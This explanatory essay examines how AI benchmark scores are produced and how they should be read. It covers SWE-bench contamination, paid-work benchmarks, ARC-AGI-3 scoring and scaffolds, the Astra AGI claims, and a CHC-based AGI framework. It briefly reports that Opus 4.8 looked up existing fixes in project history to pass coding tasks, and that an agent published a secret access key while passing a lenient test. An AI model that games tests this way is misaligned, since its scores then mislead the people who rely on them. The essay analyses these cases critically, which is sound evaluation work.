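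Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, according to a blog post by Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted internet use, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% is representative, the model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks. Because its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

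A score above the share of sound tasks doesn't necessarily mean the model cheated, but it isn't the percentage of coding problems the model can solve. The difference between 75% and 80% on a test with flawed tasks may have little to do with programming ability.

### Four benchmarks of paid work

A natural response to these problems is to test models on work that people are paid to do. Four benchmarks do this, with very different results.

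*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours and $140,000 of human work, or about 25 hours and $600 each. The score is the share of projects where human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

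OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper about another test of professional work. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, according to AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*. This is presumably the share of comparisons it won or tied. The score is no longer current, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra doesn't include GDPval.

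*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks collected from projects that professionals had already completed, and 150 of the tasks are public. The best combination tested, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks in the main results. It fully passed 38.1% of tasks in the easiest of three tiers, where its mean score was 64.7%, and none in the hardest, where its mean score was 11.2%.

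OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is a pass rate or a mean score. The same table lists Fable 5 at 48.7%. Sun and colleagues reported a pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5, and its mean score in their results works out at about 40%. A different scoring rule alone therefore can't explain OpenAI's higher figure for Fable 5, and Astra's 59.3% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 24.0%.

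AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete a workflow across several applications in a simulated company. In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. Astra scored 41.4% in September, and the top score on a later version of Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is 56.32%. The best results by department range from 43.33% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

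| Benchmark | Who judges | What the work is compared with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | A paid professional's finished project | Jobs that aren't sold as freelance projects |
| GDPval | Experts, without knowing who did the work | A person's version of the same task | Occupations outside the 44, and all sectors outside the nine that contribute most to US GDP |
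| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly scripts, sometimes a language model | Reference files and criteria from experts | Work that isn't mainly digital, or whose result is hard to check |
| AutomationBench | Scripts | A list of required and forbidden changes to company records | Everything outside sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources |

Sun and colleagues divide digital work into 55 fields and find that the Remote Labor Index covers 14 of them and GDPval 16. They drew up the list for their own benchmark, which covers all 55, so the comparison favours it. None of the four benchmarks covers manual work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations in the United States, so the 44 in GDPval are a small sample.

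### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval and 7.6% on AutomationBench. On Agents' Last Exam, it scored 7.2% in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, another scaffold.

Part of the difference in scores comes from the standard used. Suppose an agent writes a report that meets nine out of ten requirements. The report would score zero on AutomationBench and 90% with partial credit, and it would beat a person's report that missed two requirements. Because people also make mistakes, a comparison with a person is usually easier to pass than a test that requires every condition to be met.

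GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both ask human judges to compare the AI's work with a professional's, but their scores differ widely. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while an earlier model scored 83% on GDPval. The likely reason is the work itself, since the Remote Labor Index includes many long design and media projects. Clear instructions may also raise GDPval scores. Expert graders rated 89% of the tasks in its public subset as well specified.

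The mix of occupations within a single benchmark affects the overall score too. On Agents' Last Exam, the mean scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and agriculture but below 25% in education, so changing the proportions of these fields would change the overall score even with the same models.

Benchmark designers also choose how hard the tasks are. Shepard and Salimans generated theirs with the help of language models and made the easy ones harder, for example by adding irrelevant records and similar names. They based these changes on experiments that tested what was difficult for current models, so the low scores in April were partly intended. On a separate set of simple workflows, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%. A score of 9.9% therefore doesn't mean AI could do 9.9% of office work.

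Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect models that make progress on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Much of an employee's work is finding out what the task is, which these tasks don't test.

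### When automatic tests accept bad work

An automatic test can only check what its designers thought of. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the test checks only the stops, an agent can pass with a driving route. In another case, an agent put a project online as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. The agent would pass a test that checked only whether the project was online, even though most employers would not accept the work.

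OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of how common weak tests are in coding benchmarks. The engineers' most frequent diagnosis was that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69. The AI agents found this defect in only 4.1%. An incomplete fix could pass in these tasks, but the percentages don't show how many accepted fixes were incomplete. In the worst case, weak tests could add around nine percentage points to a score.

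Overly lenient tests may be more common than the audits suggest. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, and OpenAI's filter also used traces of failed attempts to find suspicious tasks. Researchers have more reason to investigate a surprising failure than a success, so evidence that tests are too strict is easier to find than evidence that they are too lenient.

Human judges can notice problems that nobody anticipated and accept good solutions that a script would reject, but they cost more and may disagree with each other. Automatic grading restricts the kind of work a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues wouldn't accept designing a role-playing game as a task, because there is no objective way to check the result, but they would accept reproducing an existing game, which a script can compare with the original. Restricting tasks in this way makes the scores more reproducible, but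 it leaves out most of the creative part of the job.

AutomationBench checks for things that should not have happened, in order to catch harmful side effects. In one task, the agent has to send news of a sale to the right team and fails if it also sends it to any of three wrong ones, so it can't pass by emailing everyone. However, the scoring scripts require exact matches, so an agent that paraphrases a required phrase can fail even if a colleague would have understood it.

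### Missing ability or unreliability

Repeating a task can show whether a model lacks an ability or uses it unreliably. An agent that lacks a necessary ability fails every time. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time fails a 50-step task 64% of the time, but has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

OpenAI reports results for repeated attempts at SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it could solve rarely or not at all. Astra improved from 88.0% to 99.2%, so almost all of its failures were on tasks it could solve, but not reliably. In real work, extra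 attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

Another method is to supply what models seem to lack. Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which software functions to use and what information to look for. With these hints, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100%, compared with 1.5% for Haiku in the normal test. The hints gave away a good deal, but the result suggests that models struggled mostly with finding the right information and functions, not with carrying out the actions.

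Different models also failed on different tasks. Claude Opus and Gemini each completed just under 10% of the AutomationBench tasks, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed. About 17% of the tasks were completed by at least one of the two models. So some of the failures were not due to an ability that AI systems in general lack.

Broken tests probably account for a smaller part of a low score. If 15.3% of the failures on OSWorld 2.0 were scored wrongly, the same share as in the audit by Dong and colleagues, scoring errors would explain about 12 of the 79 points that Opus 4.8 missed. The real figure may well be lower, because people and AI agents checked the tasks before release.

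If AGI must be able to work autonomously, as OpenAI's charter requires, a low all-or-nothing score on sound tasks is good evidence that a model isn't there yet, even if its partial score is high. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because a small gain in reliability per step can raise the score a lot. If each AutomationBench task consisted of 30 independent steps, about the number of tool calls Opus made per task, the rise in the best score from 9.9% to 56.32% would correspond to an improvement in reliability from 92.6% to 98.1% per step.

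## How the software around a model changes its score

GPT-5.4 scored 7.2% on Agents' Last Exam with one scaffold and 20.5% on the same tasks with another. The gap is larger and better documented on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The argument over whether Astra is AGI depends partly on which of these scores one uses.

### What happens between two calls

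Before each call, the scaffold assembles everything the model will read. In a game, that could include the instructions, the current screen, earlier screens and moves, and whatever the model has written so far. The scaffold can keep this material word for word, discard it, or have the model summarize it, which developers call compaction. It can also give the model tools, such as one that runs code to search the record of past moves.

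Current models write out private reasoning before they reply. Some scaffolds delete this reasoning after each call and keep only the reply. The model's next input then shows that it moved left five turns ago, but not why.

In July 2026, ARC Prize's official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move but kept a record of past moves and the model's brief notes on them, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages. Each ARC-AGI-3 screen is a 64-by-64 grid that takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most its last 42 screens. One level of a public game alone takes about 50 moves, so the model could lose the level's first screens before finishing it.

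OpenAI then let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the comparison seems fair because the model and the games stayed the same and neither setting contains information about the games.

The result also shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure from replays. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. This analysis prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's replays, where it saw similarly poor play. A replay can show that a model lost track of a game, but it took a change of scaffold to reveal that much of Sol's confusion came from missing memory.

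### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 games: 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. The player sees a grid in up to 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games avoid text, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to work out what to do by experimenting. The first level is easy, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

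Only moves count toward the score. A model may reason for any length of time before each move, and ARC Prize reports the cost of a run separately.

To find out how people do, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test center in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person could play a game only once, for at most 30 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed it.

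This is the basis for the statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments, although most individual attempts fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of those plays (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder for both people and AI.

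ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level as a number of moves. It ranks the people who completed the level from fewest moves to most and uses the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished. People who got stuck are excluded. LessWrong user momom2 objects that this guarantees high human scores and calls the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking".

That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize publishes both the rule and the replays of the public games. But a score of 100% does represent a player who completes every level at the typical pace of the people who completed it, and most of the people tested did worse. OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate the average tester's score at 48%, the figure that later appeared in the press. Some baselines also depend on very few people. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so the upper median there is the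 slower of the two results.

### The scoring formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI completes it in *a* moves, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit, not half. These are the scores for a level with a baseline of 20 moves:

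| Moves the agent needs | Level score |
|---|---|
| 18 | 115% (123% without the cap) |
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| Doesn't finish | 0% |

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* prints this formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a level to score up to 132%. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a scaffold for interactive games and uses the official scorer, gives the version above. That version matches ARC Prize's documentation, which sets the maximum at 115%.

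The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, and each level's weight is its number. The sixth level therefore counts six times as much as the first. There is a second cap, so that very efficient play on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. For a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

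The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose one agent completes all six levels of a game but always needs twice as many moves as the baseline. It scores 25%. Another agent matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, yet it scores higher, at (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29%. A score in the twenties can therefore mean that an agent learned the whole game more slowly than people do, or that it kept pace with them but got stuck halfway.

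ARC Prize also chose to square the efficiency, because a simple ratio would give 50% for using twice the human number of moves, which it considered too generous to separate good play from mediocre play. The same play by the first agent would score 50% under a simple ratio and 100% if only completion counted.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing at that point would earn only 4%. That is true for the level itself, but the levels are sequential, which suggests that the stop ends the game. If it does, a model that is slow on an early level also loses the later levels, which carry more weight.

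### The rescoring of April 2026

The rules were stricter when the benchmark launched in March. The Decoder reported at the time that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that a level could earn at most 100%. The baseline changed to the median player and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize gives two reasons for the changes. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so comparing everyone with an unusually fast player partly measured luck. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%, because the other levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

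The new baseline can change the score on a single level substantially. Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 moves. The baseline used to be 15 and is now 20, so the score of an agent that needs 30 moves rises from 25% to 44%. The new cap matters mainly for strong players. If an agent earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and 50% on the last, its total score rises from 86% to 96%.

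ARC Prize puts the net effect at half a percentage point. That is trivial for a model that scores 60%, but it is as large as the entire 0.50% score of Opus 4.6, which led the list at release. ARC Prize also published new versions of 15 games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) therefore warns that comparing scores from before and after that date mixes changes in the agents with changes in the games and the scoring. This doesn't affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models came out later.

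### Astra's results by reasoning effort

ARC Prize tested Astra on its 55 semi-private games with two scaffolds and at several settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. These are the results that ARC Prize published for the four highest settings, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
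|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Standard harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses throughout a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

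A request is a single call to the model, and one game takes many of them. This description covers memory within a conversation and mentions no transfer from one run or game to another, so it doesn't support the press claim that the adapter carries knowledge between attempts. Such a transfer would be a much more serious problem, because the scoring assumes that the player has never seen the game. If Astra restarts a level within a run, it presumably remembers what it learned, but people could also reset a level and remember.

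Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* makes two other claims about the adapter that seem wrong or at least misleading. It describes the software as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Rivals can't apply those features to their own models, but they can build something similar. The Live Science article also reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", but neither retained reasoning nor compaction is a prompt about how to play.

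More reasoning effort helps a lot with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 24 points higher at max effort than at medium, and costs little more than half as much because it needs fewer moves and therefore fewer calls. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW. This is probably because, with the Standard harness, the model spends much of its effort working out again what it understood a few moves earlier. In the cases it solved with both scaffolds, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

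The differences within the adapter column are too small to interpret. Failing one of the 55 games completely would lower the score by 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between 98.4% and 99.9%. The 99.9% is the best of several nearly identical results.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This result comes from the run with the adapter at max effort (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The cap keeps most of this advantage out of the score. Without it, a level completed with half the moves would earn about 400%. The benchmark can therefore show that a system has matched its human baseline, but not by how much the system exceeds it.

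### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

The launch coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its launch article made this comparison without mentioning the difference.

OpenAI's scorecard contained an estimate for Sol with the better memory settings. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes it as "in the ballpark of ~30%". This makes a rough comparison possible:

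| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra is much better than Sol at these games with either harness, scoring about 55 points more with the Standard harness and about 69 more with the one that has better memory. Switching from the Standard harness to the one with better memory adds about 22 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. The harness therefore has no fixed share of the total 91-point difference, because its share depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first.

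OpenAI also changed the ARC-AGI-3 score it reported for Astra at launch, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may simply have switched from the max-effort run to the high-effort run.

Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication, which TNW summarises. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival model's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI used an effort level that it doesn't sell, and two scores for Anthropic's models on a medical test went up.

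OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, describing "benchmaxxing", or repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered last-minute changes routine and suggested that companies disclose what they changed. Choosing the best run raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by about one point, so it can't explain the difference between the two scaffolds.

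### A common scaffold or the developer's own

*ARC-AGI-3* sets out ARC Prize's original position that official scores should come from a minimal scaffold without tools. If every model gets the same prompt and memory, a difference in score is more likely to reflect a difference between the models. ARC Prize also wanted to avoid measuring the human intelligence that went into a scaffold for this particular test, since a future AGI shouldn't need such help with a new task.

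ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games. One team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search its history. On a variant of a game called tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this scaffold and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both times. ARC Prize concluded from this evidence that success on games the scaffold's designers had seen doesn't carry over to other games. But tr87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked with, which suggests that the Duke scaffold carried over to some new games and not to others.

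The case for testing a model in its developer's own scaffold is that people use the model this way. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes it measures a setup OpenAI doesn't recommend.

A common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral, either. If it deletes past reasoning, a model that learned to rely on that reasoning will lose more than one that learned to write itself good notes. But all models have the same chance to write notes with the Standard harness, and Astra does this far better than Sol, so the 62.7% is a meaningful measure of how well Astra copes with poor memory.

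When developers use their own scaffolds, a difference between two companies' results could come from either the model or the software. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. Its score with that scaffold could still be below 100%, because scoring also takes the number of moves into account. Opus 5 looks far behind Astra when both use the Standard harness, but much closer when each model has a scaffold that suits it.

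ARC Prize partly anticipated this problem. In its paper, it expected the most general ideas from scaffolds to be built into the models' own services, as step-by-step reasoning already had been. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that description well, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both results side by side. But its summary tables don't make the distinction clear. *Results* lists scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026, with one score per model and no scaffold named. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results can come from either scaffold.

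### When a score is a lower bound

A student who solves seven problems out of ten in a noisy room can solve at least seven. Better conditions might raise the score, but they can't undo what the student has already done. A model's score is a lower bound in the same sense, provided that the scaffold adds no knowledge of the test. If several such scaffolds are available, the best result is the most informative:

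$$A \ge \max_{s \in N} Y_s$$

Here *Y* is the model's expected score with scaffold *s*, and *N* is the set of scaffolds that contain no knowledge of the test. *A* is the highest expected score the model could get with any scaffold in *N*.

ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of people who had solved them. A model that couldn't play at all would get a perfect score with it, so that score isn't evidence of the model's ability.

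Most scaffolds are somewhere in between. A designer who knows the games might add a hint that colored blocks are often switches, or choose tools that happen to suit grid puzzles. The more of the solution the scaffold contains, the less the model has to find out. One practical check is whether a feature also helps with unrelated tasks. Retained reasoning and compaction pass this check, since developers use them for programming and office work, so Astra's results with the adapter are a reasonable lower bound on how well it can play these games.

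The highest of several scores probably reflects some good luck, so the 98.8% average of the four adapter results in the table is a safer guide than the highest score, 99.9%.

Knowledge of a test can also get into the model itself through training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of tasks like those in a test, solve them and learn from the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colors in those tasks even though the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to reduce this risk. But if Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, its score would show that it can play them but would be much weaker evidence that it can learn something new.

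A low score doesn't set an upper bound on a model's ability, because a better scaffold may raise the score. If OpenAI's estimate is right, Sol's 7.8% understated its ability to learn these games by around 22 points. GPT-5's 17.9 points on StuLife may also understate its ability. To conclude from a low score that a model can't do something, one would have to show that reasonable scaffolds don't change the result much.

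### How much scaffolds matter on other benchmarks

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison covers one benchmark and one feature of a scaffold, retained reasoning. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of agents that divided the work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis, office work and programming. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across 260 combinations.

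They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work separately and pool their results. In the second, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In the third, the agents talk directly to each other. The fourth has both a coordinator and direct communication between agents.

The largest improvement over a single agent was 80.8%, for a team with a coordinator on financial analysis. The largest drop was 70.0%, for agents working separately on a planning task in a game. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on that task, by at least 39%. On web browsing, agents that talked to each other gained only 9.2%. These percentages are relative, so if a single agent scored 40%, a team that improved on it by 80.8% would score about 72%, and a team that did 70.0% worse would score 12%.

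Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Agents can research different parts of a company's finances at the same time. But when each step of a plan depends on the one before, agents that divide the work have to share information in short messages, which lose some of it. Because the total budget was fixed, each agent also had less of it for reasoning. Teams without a coordinator let more errors through, and adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%.

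The study doesn't test memory, so its figures don't apply to Astra. But they make it unlikely that a general formula could correct a score for the effect of the scaffold. The study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations it hadn't seen. A scaffold that raises scores on one benchmark may lower them on another, so a model that scores poorly on a planning test might have been given an unsuitable scaffold.

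### What people concluded about AGI

Live Science quotes Greg Brockman as saying at Astra's launch that if we look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it's going to be about this time". He didn't base this on ARC-AGI-3 alone. OpenAI's launch page makes the narrower claim that Astra saturates the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

ARC Prize disagrees with Brockman. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model ARC Prize had ever tested and a sign of meaningful progress toward generalization, but added that ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra is AGI. According to TNW, co-founder Mike Knoop thinks there isn't enough evidence so far to call it that. Kamradt also pointed out that ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

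This is consistent, but ARC Prize had also used the low scores as evidence that AGI had not been reached. When it published its human data, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Now that Astra plays the games very well, that claim needs other support. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models, unlike people, can reason well only in fields they already know a lot about. But the games were designed so that outside knowledge would be of little use, so Astra's result counts against this argument too, unless it trained on similar games.

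Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive" and noted multiple reports that it was a genuine advance. His post, "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", is quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus also felt vindicated, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of the games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. According to gleem, he still needs to see more. His praise is about how Astra works, not whether it is AGI.

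intenex argues that the dispute about scaffolds doesn't matter much, because if a model and its scaffold together get a nearly perfect score, the combination must effectively be AGI. The first half of this argument is reasonable. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and people also rely on their memory when they play. The second half doesn't follow, even if one ignores the 62.7% entirely, because 55 grid games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

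## An AGI percentage built from ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to build a much broader measure that covers nearly all mental abilities. Their framework, published in October 2025, divides these abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, or 58% in an earlier version of the paper.

### Where the ten domains come from

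The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People with a large vocabulary, for example, tend to read well, but they aren't necessarily quick at finding a symbol on a crowded page. Psychologists then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these patterns.

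CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and each contains narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have moved toward this scheme since the late 1990s. Kevin McGrew, who has written many of the main papers on CHC theory, and Gary Marcus are co-authors of the AGI framework.

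Here are the points for both models, with one example task from each domain:

| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
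| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what someone says in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
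| Speed | Say at once which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. At least 12 of them came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory. Mathematics and reasoning added another 13. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change.

Scores for models later than GPT-5 are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A score for GPT-6 Astra would be useful, since in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Greg Brockman in saying that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test.

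### How a model earns its points

The framework describes tasks, gives examples and sometimes names an existing benchmark with a pass mark, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model and award the points by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts:

| Part | Standard for full points | Points available | GPT-5 |
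|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on a set of logic puzzles, the human level | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | 90th percentile of people at completing patterns, both as pictures and in words | 4 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Human-level scores on two tests of what characters in a story know | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | At least 90% on two planning tests | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning | 1 | 0 |

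Most of these standards are pass marks. People score 87.5% and 85.4% on the two theory-of-mind tests, so a model that scored 85% on both would get nothing. On the induction test, a model below the median person also gets nothing, and one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets half the points. GPT-4's zero for reasoning therefore means only that it stayed below the pass mark in every part.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the card-sorting game as related to ARC-AGI-3. If the two measure much the same thing, the ability behind Astra's 99.9% score counts for about one point out of 100 in this framework.

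For long-term memory storage, the grader tells the model something, ends the session and asks about it in a new one. The delay is usually 48 hours' "worth of experiences", or a week's for some tasks. One task is to retell the plot of a 3,000-word story. In others, the model has to name people from their faces or voices, apply a made-up cipher, or keep following a user's request to sign off emails in a certain way. Most people would find these tasks easy or at least manageable, but GPT-5 got no points for any of them. The rules forbid external tools such as internet search, so the result depends on what counts as a tool.

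### What a person would score

A typical well-educated adult would not score 100% because of how the framework awards points, even though 100% is supposed to mean human-level intelligence.

A system earns each of the ten points for speed by being at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. It earns six more points, for fluency, by producing at least as many ideas, words or drawings in a given time as the typical well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults would miss any given one of these 16 points, so an average member of the group would lose about eight of them and score about 92%, even with full marks for everything else.

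Full marks are also unlikely in other areas. Full points for induction require a result that only one person in ten achieves, and the mathematics tasks include competition problems. One point is for generating a short video, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the framework tests, rather than someone with a college degree.

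GPT-5 is therefore 43 points short of an unusually able person. The gap to a typical graduate is smaller, but we cannot tell by how much without human scores on the whole set of tasks.

Ability beyond the required level also adds nothing to the total. For science, a model gets full points for two of physics, chemistry and biology, and gets no more for the third. GPT-5 has 10 points for mathematics, and a model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would have 10 as well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this because they want to measure breadth, but it means a model at 57% can be far better than people at some things.

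### What equal weights assume

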